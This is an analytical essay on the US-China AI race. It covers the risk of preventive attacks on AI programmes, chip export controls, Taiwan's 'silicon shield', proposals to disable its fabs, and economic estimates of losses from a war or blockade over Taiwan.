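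Fearon has the better argument about what AI could do to nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the defender's weapons, because the defender needs only a few to survive, and submarines are already at sea. But a frightened government may attack before it knows whether Fearon is right. He accepts that faster progress could cause more panic, and thinks the main danger is that in a crisis each side will fear that the other is about to strike first.

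Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too quick to discount superintelligence on the grounds that it is hard to define. They point out that people before modern medicine could not have imagined viruses, but viruses were still dangerous. They also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly.

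For now, leaders' disbelief in superintelligence probably makes an attack less likely, though Rendall and colleagues note that it also makes them complacent about losing control of AI. This disbelief may disappear quickly. A government that had ignored the technology for years could suddenly become convinced that it had only months to act, and would have little time to try anything other than force.

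China also might not want to stop American AI. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and say that much of the talk of a race comes from the United States. Mueller's chapter suggests that Chinese leaders might let the Americans get to AGI first, steal as much of the work as possible, and rely on China to put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the research they planned to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

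This strategy makes sense while China's best models are only months behind America's despite China having a small fraction of the compute. It would make less sense if American companies stopped releasing their best models and protected them well enough to keep spies out. Better security could therefore make China more willing to attack, even though it would also deprive China of American research.

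### Would more openness help?

Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments do not know what their rivals can do. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly uncertain about each other from 1945 to 1962, and they had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps therefore thinks faster development could be safer, as long as governments can see roughly how much compute their rivals use and how well their rivals' models perform. AGI might also help governments predict how a rival would react in a crisis.

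More openness would help prevent wars that begin with a misjudgement. It would help less with the commitment problem, because the countries in the earlier example know all the numbers and still fight. A government that could see its rival's progress clearly could also see when its own last chance to attack would come. Faster development could make the commitment problem worse by shortening the period before power shifts. With the earlier numbers, if k falls from 40% to 10%, the cost of war needed to rule out an attack rises from 10 to 40.

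Kreps's argument works better if AGI does not give one country a sudden advantage. She sees AGI as a tool for planning and prediction that rivals could develop separately and use with common standards, and she expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Under those conditions, no country would face a last chance to attack. If AGI arrives much sooner and the first country to build it keeps it secret, her remedy could make preventive war more likely.

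### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have used force to stop a rival from getting a powerful technology. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither country attacked.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which countries attacked nuclear programmes or considered doing so. Countries were more likely to do either when they had fought the country with the programme before, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests were far apart. All three conditions hold for the United States as a potential attacker of China, whose troops fought Americans in Korea. Only the first and third hold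 for China as a potential attacker, because the United States is not highly autocratic. The study therefore suggests, if anything, that the United States is the more likely attacker, although it is ahead.

An attack may not end a country's weapons programme or the conflict over it. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of the main sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was up to two years. Eight months after the strikes, the United States and Iran were at war. Iraq expanded its nuclear programme in secret after Israel attacked it in 1981.

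These cases are a poor guide to what China would do about American AI. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and their attackers were stronger. China would be attacking the territory of a stronger, nuclear-armed country. Iran did strike commercial data centres in the Gulf in 2026, but it was already at war.

An AI programme would also be harder to destroy than a nuclear weapons programme, which depends on a few specialised plants and on material that takes years to produce. Compute is spread over many commercial data centres, and developers can copy a trained model to another site in hours. Bombing those data centres would also cut off banks, hospitals and other ordinary customers, and the attacker could not point to a treaty that the target had broken, as Iran's critics could.

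Even a successful attack might not delay the leader for long enough. If China had a seventh of American compute and its stock grew 2.5-fold each year, American compute would have to stop growing for just over two years before China caught up. China's models are much closer to American ones, so a delay of three to nine months might be enough for them to catch up. But the United States could then use its remaining compute to pull ahead again, and it would have much more reason to treat China as an enemy.

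Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 is in some ways a better comparison. Mueller cites Japan as a country that started a disastrous war out of desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel just as desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, much as it now restricts China's supply of chips. But Japan did not have to worry about nuclear retaliation, as China would. China also still has its own chip factories and can rent or smuggle foreign chips, so American restrictions would have to become much more effective before it was in a comparable position.

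### Making an attack less tempting

Mutual sabotage is one proposal for keeping either country from trying to build superintelligence. Other proposals are meant to remove the reason for an attack or make an attack less useful.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They acknowledge the commitment problem. A government that planned to abuse its power would make the same promises as one that did not, then break them once it was strong enough. A penalty for breaking them that looks large today might not deter a country that AI had made enormously rich. Even if today's leaders were sincere, having so much power might change them, and their successors might not be sincere.

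The usual ways of making a promise believable are also weak here. A government that breaks its word normally loses the cooperation of others, but a dominant country may not need that cooperation. Its own voters might not care about a broken promise to an enemy, especially if they benefited from it.

Patell and Guest therefore also look for ways to make an attack on other countries difficult or impossible. Their ideas include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, using hardware to keep models from gaining certain capabilities, and changing the government's rules for using AI and going to war. They call some of the more powerful mechanisms speculative because the technology does not exist yet.

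They accept that no measure is likely to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain overwhelming power and wants to use it. But real governments are less certain. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 40% chance that AI can give one country lasting dominance, a 50% chance that the United States is on course to get it, and a 50% chance that it would then destroy the Chinese state. Multiplied together, these give a 10% chance that the Chinese state is destroyed. Measures that halved the last of the three figures would cut that danger to 5%, which might be too low to justify a war. If Chinese leaders were sure of American dominance, the same measures would only cut the danger from 50% to 25%.

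Restraint would therefore work best if it started early, while China still doubted that superintelligence was possible. It might not have to be permanent, because China might expect to catch up eventually. The United States would have to include private companies in any promise of restraint. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, AlphaGo, as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it.

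Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy would prepare the United States for the arrival of AGI without trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an enemy's new AI weapons. Attacking American AI would then achieve less, and the United States would have less reason to panic if China got ahead. The strategy is inspired by the changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

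In terms of Fearon's condition, protecting American data centres lowers China's chance of a successful attack now, but it does not improve China's position after the United States has AGI. The prospect of being in that weaker position is what would make China want to attack. The strategy would be more stabilising if China could also withstand an American breakthrough. American officials would probably find this hard to accept, because it would mean giving up some of the advantage they are racing for.

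Mueller adds that protection is expensive and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. Threatening retaliation costs less, but it works poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. Some ways of making the threat more believable conflict with other safety advice. Mueller mentions putting likely targets near civilians to make an attack more likely to escalate, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

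Fear of other disasters might also help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI with the wrong goals. These shared dangers could give rivals a reason to cooperate on stopping the spread of dangerous AI, even if they did not trust each other.

### What a simulation can show

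No country has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AGI programme, so researchers have begun to simulate the decision. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors in the AI race might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down. It also explores how players' beliefs about the timing of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. RAND treats the early results as initial observations and hypotheses, so they are not yet evidence of how likely an attack is.

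War games are most useful for learning how people reach a decision. War on the Rocks, a national security website, stresses the discussion afterwards, in which players explain their reasoning. Organisers might learn, for instance, which intelligence reports the players ignored, or whether working in a team made them more aggressive.

Games are much less useful for estimating probabilities. War on the Rocks also reports that most wargames described as analytic have not properly measured statistical significance or included enough control games. Most organisers lack the resources to repeat a game many times. If ten games ended without an attack, the true rate of attack could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, even if the players behaved exactly as real leaders would.

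AI players could let researchers run thousands of war games cheaply. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute, but they say nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. Thousands of such games would give a precise estimate of how often the models attack, which may be very different from how often a president or party leader would.

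## Does dependence on Taiwan's chips prevent a war?

China might also hold back from attacking Taiwan because it would lose chips it needs, or because the United States would fight to protect its own supply. People call this protection the silicon shield. According to an analysis in the online magazine Domino Theory, the journalist Craig Addison proposed the idea in 2000, arguing that the United States, Japan and Europe would not let China stop Taiwan's exports of computer hardware. The argument that China would hurt itself by attacking is now at least as common.

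Either argument can fail while the other holds. If China no longer needed Taiwan's chips, it might still fear American intervention. If the United States had enough chip factories at home, it might stay out of a war, but China could still need Taiwan's chips too much to start one.

### What China still gets from Taiwan

Chinese companies have had four ways to use AI chips made in Taiwan. They could send their own designs to TSMC, buy Nvidia chips under an American licence, rent computing time in other countries, or smuggle chips in.

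TSMC is now turning away much of the work from Chinese chip designers. Under American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026, it will halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). That mostly leaves Chinese designers with 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are more than a decade old. In July, Beijing had not yet decided on its own proposal to keep advanced Chinese designs out of foreign foundries, according to The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026), but Washington has since imposed much of the same restriction.

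Licensed sales have also stopped. In January the United States began to review, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's best chip. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires sellers to certify that exports will not delay American orders, and it limits shipments to China to half of what American customers receive. China then restricted imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each approved company could have up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Together, those chips have about two thirds as much compute as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

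On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion of them and related products in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Renting foreign data centres was probably China's largest remaining source of advanced compute. The Institute for Progress had forecast that it would provide nearly a third of the country's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7% (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). A US rule of 16 November now restricts this remote access. It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Tencent's president, Martin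 Lau, said everyone in China would have less advanced compute and the rule would probably affect the training of Tencent's next models (Hürriyet Daily News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*).

If the United States enforces these rules well, China will have much less to lose from a halt in Taiwan's production of AI chips.

### Would China be hurting itself?

Stopping the chips would hurt both countries, and Beijing might welcome the American loss. Suppose the two countries share all of Taiwan's AI chips, and China gets a share z. Suppose also that Beijing values depriving the United States of one chip at v times the value of a chip of its own. On AI chips alone, China loses by stopping production only if

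z > v/(1 + v).

| Value to Beijing of an American chip lost (v) | Share of Taiwan's AI chips China would need to be getting |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |

China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, including chips it made itself. Its need for AI chips therefore deters it from war only if it cares very little about slowing the United States down. If Beijing cared half as much about the United States losing a chip as about losing one itself, the United States would have to let China have a third of the supply to deter it. That would leave the United States with only twice China's share.

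AI chips are a small part of what China would lose in a war, though. Taiwan also makes ordinary chips for the phones, cars and machines that Chinese factories assemble, and economic models of a war include large losses from sanctions and reduced trade. Soldiers would also die, and there would be a risk of nuclear war. The supply of AI chips could probably change Beijing's decision only if it was already close.

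History doesn't settle how well the shield has worked. Domino Theory argues that Chinese military pressure has grown as the shield has weakened, and counts seven major exercises around Taiwan since Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited in August 2022. But the first of these exercises came two months before the October 2022 export controls, and Pelosi's visit is a more obvious cause. The earlier decades of peace are also weak evidence that the shield worked, because in 2000 China's military was not equipped to take the island.

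Dependence on Taiwan's chips can even make the fabs a target. In May 2022, Chen Wenling, a Chinese economist at a state-linked think tank, said publicly that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions.

### Should the United States keep China dependent?

Ben Thompson argues in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, that export controls have made a Chinese attack on Taiwan more likely. In his view, China has a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC, but American restrictions forced Chinese companies to manage with worse chips from their own factories. Meanwhile, the American AI industry came to depend completely on TSMC, so he thinks destroying it would now hurt the United States much more than China.

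He also thinks the controls could change when China wants to act. China has been able to wait because its military and industrial position improves each year. But waiting would become dangerous for China if the United States were about to get AI that would decide a war and China could not get it. A later Stratechery essay says China's best strategy would then be to take TSMC out of action.

Thompson would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei manufacture at TSMC. He would also tighten the ban on selling chipmaking machines to China, so that Chinese factories could not replace TSMC. He admits that this would greatly help Chinese AI, and he considers some of his proposals distasteful or even dangerous.

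Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to giving China that help. At Davos in January 2026 he called the planned H200 sales "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". According to Domino Theory, he sees these chips as a key input to AI systems that will change the balance of power. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser who designed the Biden administration's controls, similarly argues that if China's main problem is too little compute, selling it powerful chips solves that problem.

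Both sides in this dispute think AI could be decisive. Amodei worries about what China could do with the technology, while Thompson worries about what China would do to keep the United States from being the only country that has it. Most Chinese leaders don't seem to expect AI to decide a war now, and as long as that is true, the danger Thompson describes is much smaller.

Selling chips to China has another drawback as a way of keeping it dependent. The chips it has already bought would keep working after the fabs were gone. If China bought another 10 million H100-equivalents, it would have more than three times its present stock, and starting a war would put only its future supply at risk.

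Renting chips to China avoids some of this problem, because an American company could cut off a Chinese customer on the first day of a war. China would keep any models it had already trained, but it would lose the chips it needed to run many copies of them. If the aim is to make China depend on Taiwan, renting is better than selling. However, the rule of 16 November blocks renting, the option that best suits Thompson's argument.

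Beijing would also have to accept dependence, and it is aware of the risk. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Donald Trump that every dollar China spent on Nvidia chips was a dollar less for Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, spoke of keeping China addicted to inferior American chips. Chinese commentators have called the chips "sugar-coated bullets", Mao's phrase for tempting offers that weaken those who accept them. In November 2025 China banned American AI chips from data centres that receive state money.

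Chinese companies would still like to buy American chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, about $4.2 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026). Tencent and ByteDance now expect to put domestic chips first. Thompson is probably right that the companies prefer TSMC's chips, but the government decides whether they can buy them.

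### What if unification has little to do with chips?

Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that AI has changed Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to bringing it under the party's rule. China also seems to assume it will have to build its AI industry without Taiwan's fabs. Hsiao says that if Xi wanted the island for its chips, it would make little sense for him to stop Chinese companies from using them.

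This is a good argument against the idea that China would invade to capture TSMC, but weaker evidence that chips do not matter to the decision at all. A government can want something for historical reasons and still wait until the losses from taking it would be acceptable. China reduces those losses by learning to do without Taiwan's chips, though it may simply be reacting to American controls.

Hsiao wants Washington to use its dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for stability, both at home and in Beijing. The case should be easier to make at home. If Beijing wants Taiwan mainly for non-economic reasons, appeals to its economic interests will probably have a limited effect.

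Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, also expect politics to matter most in Beijing. They think the AI race could still give China another reason to attack, because one attack could both win Taiwan and cut off America's chip supply. They cite China's weak economy, corruption scandals in its armed forces and its soldiers' lack of combat experience as reasons against attacking.

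### Would the United States fight for the fabs?

American companies need Taiwan's chips more than ever, since the five main hyperscalers were expected to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. This dependence gives Washington a strong reason to threaten war if China attacks, but a weaker reason to carry out the threat, because fighting would probably not save the chip factories.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose losing Taiwan's chips would cost the United States $1.5 trillion. To save the chips, a 10% chance of repelling an invasion with the fabs still working would justify up to $150 billion in extra war costs, while a 60% chance of breaking a blockade with the fabs intact would justify up to $900 billion. The need for chips should therefore make the United States more willing to resist a blockade than an invasion. But a country that badly needs the chips might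 also accept a deal with Beijing that harms Taiwan in order to restore shipments.

Although the AI boom has made the United States more dependent on Taiwan's chips, it is hard to find a sign that it has made Washington more willing to fight for the island. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's state news agency said that Trump had told Xi the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). This was not a retreat, because American officials have used that phrase for decades.

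Taiwan's leaders now play down the shield. President Lai Ching-te says American support began before Taiwan's chip industry mattered, and points to the Taiwan Relations Act, a 1979 American law. Chen Ming-chi, the deputy foreign minister, says he is "not a true believer in the silicon shield" and that Taiwan mattered earlier because of its geography, values and democracy. They have an interest in saying so while TSMC is building factories in Arizona, but the history supports them. The United States sent aircraft carriers towards Taiwan during the crisis of 1996, four years before Addison wrote about the shield.

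### Moving the fabs to America

In January 2026 Taiwanese technology companies agreed to invest $250 billion in American production, and their government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States capped its tariffs on Taiwanese goods at 15%. The US Commerce Department wants 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to America. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted production for American customers to be split equally between Taiwan and the United States.

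Each fab that moves out of Taiwan reduces the harm a war would do to the United States. If Taiwan's supply were cut off for a year, losing 50% of AI chips instead of 90% would delay the growth of compute by about five months instead of ten. An American president would then have less reason to risk a war over Taiwan, and Beijing might realize this. In polls, most Taiwanese say that moving fabs weakens the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry, and more than 80% think TSMC is investing in America because of American pressure.

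American officials answer that the investments tie Taiwan's industry to the American economy and so make the island more worth defending. This is only partly convincing, because the ties that would make Washington defend Taiwan depend on factories there, and the policy is meant to reduce American reliance on those factories.

A better reply is that moving fabs out of Taiwan also reduces what China could gain by attacking. If destroying Taiwan's fabs would set American AI back by five months instead of ten, China would have less reason to do it. The United States would also have less reason to defend Taiwan, and which effect is larger depends on whether China fears American forces more than American AI.

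The years before the new fabs can work on their own may be the most dangerous. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call this period a shrinking window, because an attack would do the most damage to American AI before the Arizona plants can replace Taiwan's. They do not expect much independence before 2030. Xi has told his armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and he faces a party congress late that year. Taiwan and the United States both hold presidential elections in 2028.

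Most of the industry is staying in Taiwan for now. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, assured Taiwan in 2025 that the company would build 11 new fabs on the island, and its finance chief has said that most leading-edge production will remain there for practical reasons. Taiwanese companies also make more than 90% of the world's AI servers. The fall in American dependence is therefore mostly still to come, but Beijing can act in anticipation of it.

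### Disabling the fabs

Some strategists have suggested that Taiwan or the United States should threaten to destroy the fabs if China invades. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris made the best-known case for this in 2021. Making the threat would warn Beijing that it could not capture the industry, and carrying it out would prevent China from using the fabs.

Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan could deter an invasion by threatening to destroy its own fabs. Carrying out the threat would wreck the centre of Taiwan's economy, so Beijing might not believe it. Even if Beijing did, the Chinese Communist Party cares more about unification than about chips. The plan could also hurt Taiwan's defence. If Washington recommended it, people in Taiwan might conclude that American help was not coming. China could claim that it had tried to save the industry while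 separatists blew it up. The United States would also have less reason to launch a counter-offensive once the fabs were gone.

Export controls further weaken Taiwan's threat to destroy its fabs. China cannot lose access to chips it already can't buy, and if it wants to deprive the United States of them, destroying the fabs would achieve that. The threat would work better if China depended on TSMC or expected to run the captured fabs well. But the fabs would probably be of little use to China even if captured intact, so most of the deterrent exists without a plan to destroy them.

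Yadav and Reason find quiet sabotage more believable than demolition. Taiwan could damage the most delicate equipment, such as photomasks, the patterned plates used to print circuits, without destroying whole buildings, and it could wait longer to decide. In 2022 the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau suggested that China could not make a captured TSMC productive. A third plan, to evacuate the engineers who know how to run the fabs, seems less practical because someone would have to identify the few who could not be replaced and get them off the island during a war.

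Sabotage is still mainly a way to limit China's gains after deterrence has failed. It would do nothing to keep American data centres supplied.

### Present trade and expected trade

According to the silicon shield argument, trade is a reason for peace. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that a country's current trade matters less than the trade it expects in the future, a view he calls trade expectations theory. A country that depends on trade has a good reason to keep the peace if it expects that trade to continue, but the same dependence can push it towards war if it expects a rival to cut it off.

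Suppose trade is worth 10 to a country if it continues, and losing it costs L. If p is the chance that trade continues, peace is worth

10p − (1 − p)L.

The table compares a very dependent country (L = 20) with a less dependent one (L = 5), assuming that war would be worth −8 to either.

| Chance that trade continues | Value of peace if very dependent | Value of peace if less dependent |
|---|---|---|
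| 90% | 7 | 8.5 |
| 50% | −5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | −14 | −2 |

The very dependent country prefers war once the chance that trade continues falls below 40%, while the less dependent country never does. This is a serious problem for Thompson's plan, which would make China depend on TSMC while also denying it the machines to build a replacement. The plan could make war less likely if Chinese leaders trusted the United States to keep selling, but if they expected another ban, they would be in the most dangerous position in the table.

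Unlike Japan in 1941, which could hope to replace American oil by conquering oil fields in Southeast Asia, China could not restore its chip supply by fighting over the fabs. An attack would therefore be worth less to China, whose main gain would be the damage to American AI.

Expectations for trade in general are mixed. On 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American industry needs, and soon after a Chinese airline agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft. Xi appears to want calm relations before the 2027 party congress. But within days the United States announced plans for new 20% tariffs and warned that it could double them if talks failed, and China restricted exports of advanced robots, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The two countries' trade truce expires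 in January 2027.

Expectations for future chip trade are worse, because the United States has changed its rules so often. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years. A Chinese company can hardly plan a data centre around that suggestion, particularly since Trump's term ends in January 2029. To restrain China through future trade, Washington would need to offer terms that Beijing expected the next president to honour.

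## What estimates of war losses say about the market for compute

Estimates of how much China and the United States would lose in a war over Taiwan vary widely. The loss of 6.6% of US GDP used in the break-even calculation comes from Bloomberg Economics. In its February 2026 model, the world loses $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP, in the first year of a war between the two powers. In other studies, China's loss ranges from slightly more than the American loss to several times as much.

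None of these percentages applies directly to compute. If the American economy shrank by 6.6%, investment in AI could collapse or hardly change.

### Inside the Bloomberg model

Most of the damage in the model starts with a shortage of chips. Without Taiwan, the world would lose 62% of its supply of cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of its supply of less advanced ones. For a war, the model also assumes that China stops exporting chips and that sanctions and blocked shipping disrupt chipmakers elsewhere.

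It then applies what supply chain experts call the "golden screw" rule. A carmaker cannot sell a car that lacks one cheap chip, so the model cuts the output of chip-using industries by the same percentage as their chip supply. Outside China, output falls by 75% for advanced electronics such as smartphones and by 65% for cars, machinery and other goods that use older chips. China's manufacturers face a shortfall of only 30%, because China keeps its own chips. The model also traces the losses to suppliers, such as metal producers that sell to car factories.

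The second source of damage is lost trade. In the modeled war, the United States and China stop trading with each other, and China and U.S. allies put 50% tariffs on each other's goods. The tariffs also represent other economic pressure, such as financial sanctions and export bans. Ports in China, Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asia lose capacity too. If an industry loses both chips and export markets, the model counts only the larger loss, because a factory that can't build cars loses nothing more when it can't ship them.

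The third is finance. The model raises the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, by five standard deviations. That is about as much as it rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Industries that use chips as parts produce 5.3% of the world's output. Even if all of them lost 75% of their production, the direct loss would be only 4% of world GDP, so more than half of the estimated 9.6% loss must come from their suppliers, lost trade and financial markets. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 percentage points of South Korea's 23% loss to chips, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance. If other countries have a similar split, the financial shock accounts for little of the loss in this model.

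A blockade does less damage because the trade and financial shocks are smaller. World GDP falls by 5.3%, China's by 8.9% and America's by 3.2%. In the model, both the war and the blockade last a year, although Bloomberg Economics thinks a war might plausibly last a few months and a blockade would probably end much sooner than a year.

### What the 2021 chip shortage showed

The golden screw rule was partly tested in 2021, when economies reopened after the pandemic and demand for chips exceeded supply. Car production fell by about 13% on average in Europe, nearly 20% in Germany and more than 25% in Italy, according to Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*. The Center for Global Development's *Shock-Proofing the Semiconductor Supply Chain* says the shortage also reduced output of household goods and electronics, and puts the losses at up to $500 billion. Bloomberg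 Economics estimates that a year-long blockade would cost the world nearly $6 trillion, about twelve times that upper figure.

The shortage confirmed that a lack of cheap parts can stop expensive factories. But the rule probably overstates the loss, because manufacturers can save their chips for the products that bring in the most revenue. Suppose a carmaker normally builds 50 cars worth $60,000 each and 50 worth $20,000 each, but has chips for only 70. If it builds all the expensive cars and 20 of the cheap ones, the 30% loss of chips reduces its revenue by only 15%.

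The estimate could also be too low. Some products need a particular Taiwanese chip that no other company makes, so a manufacturer may have to stop production even if other chips are plentiful. Bloomberg Economics calculates that if all chip-dependent production halted, a war would cost the world more than 15% of its GDP.

### Why the estimate for China has fallen

An earlier version of the Bloomberg Economics model, published in January 2024, put China's loss in a war at 16.7%. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* describes that version in detail. The estimate fell to 11% in the February 2026 version and appears to have fallen again since. In June, Leonard's *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (2026) reported newer Bloomberg figures in which Germany would lose about 14%, roughly twice as much as the United States or China. That implies a loss of about 7% for China. Rambler's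 *Подсчитаны потери ЕС при возможном военном конфликте США и КНР* gives the American figure as 7.3%.

| Scenario and date of estimate | United States | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, January 2024 | 6.7% | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| War, February 2026 | 6.6% | 11% | 9.6% |
| War, June 2026 | 7.3% | about 7% | over 8% |
| Blockade, January 2024 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 5% |
| Blockade, February 2026 | 3.2% | 8.9% | 5.3% |

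Between the first two versions of its estimate, Bloomberg Economics replaced its 2018 trade data with data for 2022 and changed its trade model. The 2024 version used a general model of world trade from the World Trade Organization, while the 2026 version tracks lost exports by port and industry. The 2024 version also assumed that China would have no access to advanced chips in a war, whereas the 2026 version counts the chips that China makes and would stop exporting as part of China's supply.

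The estimate of China's loss in a blockade stayed at 8.9%, so newer data alone probably doesn't explain the change. A more likely reason is that the estimates treat China's wartime chip supply differently.

This matters for deterrence because it changes the estimated cost of turning a blockade into a war. That step would cost China another 7.8% of GDP on the 2024 figures, but only 2.1% on the February 2026 figures. It would cost the United States another 3.4% on both. If the newer model is right, China has much less economic reason to stop at a blockade, while the United States has as much reason as before to avoid fighting to break one.

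The June figures would weaken deterrence further, since they show the two countries losing about equally. But they put China's loss in a war below its February loss in a blockade, so the assumptions must have changed again, and those two numbers shouldn't be compared directly. Chinese leaders may also rely on their own estimates. A revision by Bloomberg changes the estimated cost of a war, not the cost itself, though it may reflect the fact that China now makes more of the chips it needs.

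### Why other studies get different answers

Rhodium Group estimates that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. A German Marshall Fund report described by Taipei Times (2026) cites Rhodium's estimate of $2 trillion to $3 trillion alongside Bloomberg's $10 trillion. The two figures measure different things, so Rhodium's lower figure does not mean its outlook is more optimistic.

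Rhodium's total has three main parts. Companies that make electronics, computers and cars could lose $1.6 trillion a year in revenue, assuming revenue falls in proportion to the share of chips they get from TSMC. Taiwan's other trade with the world adds $565 billion, and Chinese trade that would lose its bank financing adds $270 billion. Rhodium says the total is activity at risk when a blockade begins, not lost GDP. Lost revenue overstates lost output, because the price of a phone includes parts that other companies made. But Rhodium leaves out fighting, sanctions and most of the later effects, and calls its total a minimum.

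A separate study by Rhodium and the Atlantic Council, which Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post, found that full sanctions on China by the Group of Seven rich democracies would cost the world economy $3 trillion. That estimate covers one response to a war, and adding it to the Bloomberg figure would count some of the same lost trade twice.

The largest estimate of American losses comes from a confidential 2022 study by the consulting firm McKinsey for the Semiconductor Industry Association. It found that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce American output by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%, or $2.8 trillion, according to Mickle, in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Those losses are much larger than Bloomberg's for a blockade, so McKinsey probably assumed that each missing chip would stop more production. The Biden administration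 had encouraged the study while seeking about $50 billion in subsidies for American chip plants, and a high estimate of losses supported its case. But McKinsey found that many of the largest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months, whereas Bloomberg Economics expects stocks to run out within weeks.

*War with China* (Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola, RAND, 2016) estimates that a severe, year-long war would reduce China's GDP by 25% to 35% and America's by 5% to 10%. The estimates cover lost trade, consumption and income from foreign investment, so they don't treat chips separately. China would lose more because most of its trade with the world would have to cross a war zone in the western Pacific, while most of the damage to American trade would be to trade with China. Exports also make up 20% of China's GDP but only 10% of America's, according to the Taipei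 Times.

The estimates differ much more for China than for the United States. In a war or a complete loss of Taiwan's chips, the American loss is between 5% and 11% in all the studies, while China's ranges from about 7% to 35%. The estimates for China differ mainly in how much of its trade would survive.

### Why compute does not follow GDP

The United States would lose about twice as much GDP in a war as in a blockade, but it would lose nearly the same amount of new compute. Either event would cut off about 90% of new AI chips, compared with the 62% the model uses for cutting-edge logic chips and the 31% for older ones.

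AI companies also use chips differently from the industries in the model. Bloomberg Economics applies its golden screw rule to makers of computers and electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, motor vehicles and other transport equipment. These manufacturers need new chips for everything they sell, whereas a hyperscaler can keep selling computing time on the chips it has and needs new ones only to grow. So in the first year, a cut-off would do more harm to Apple, which could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales, than to a hyperscaler whose data centres are already full of chips.

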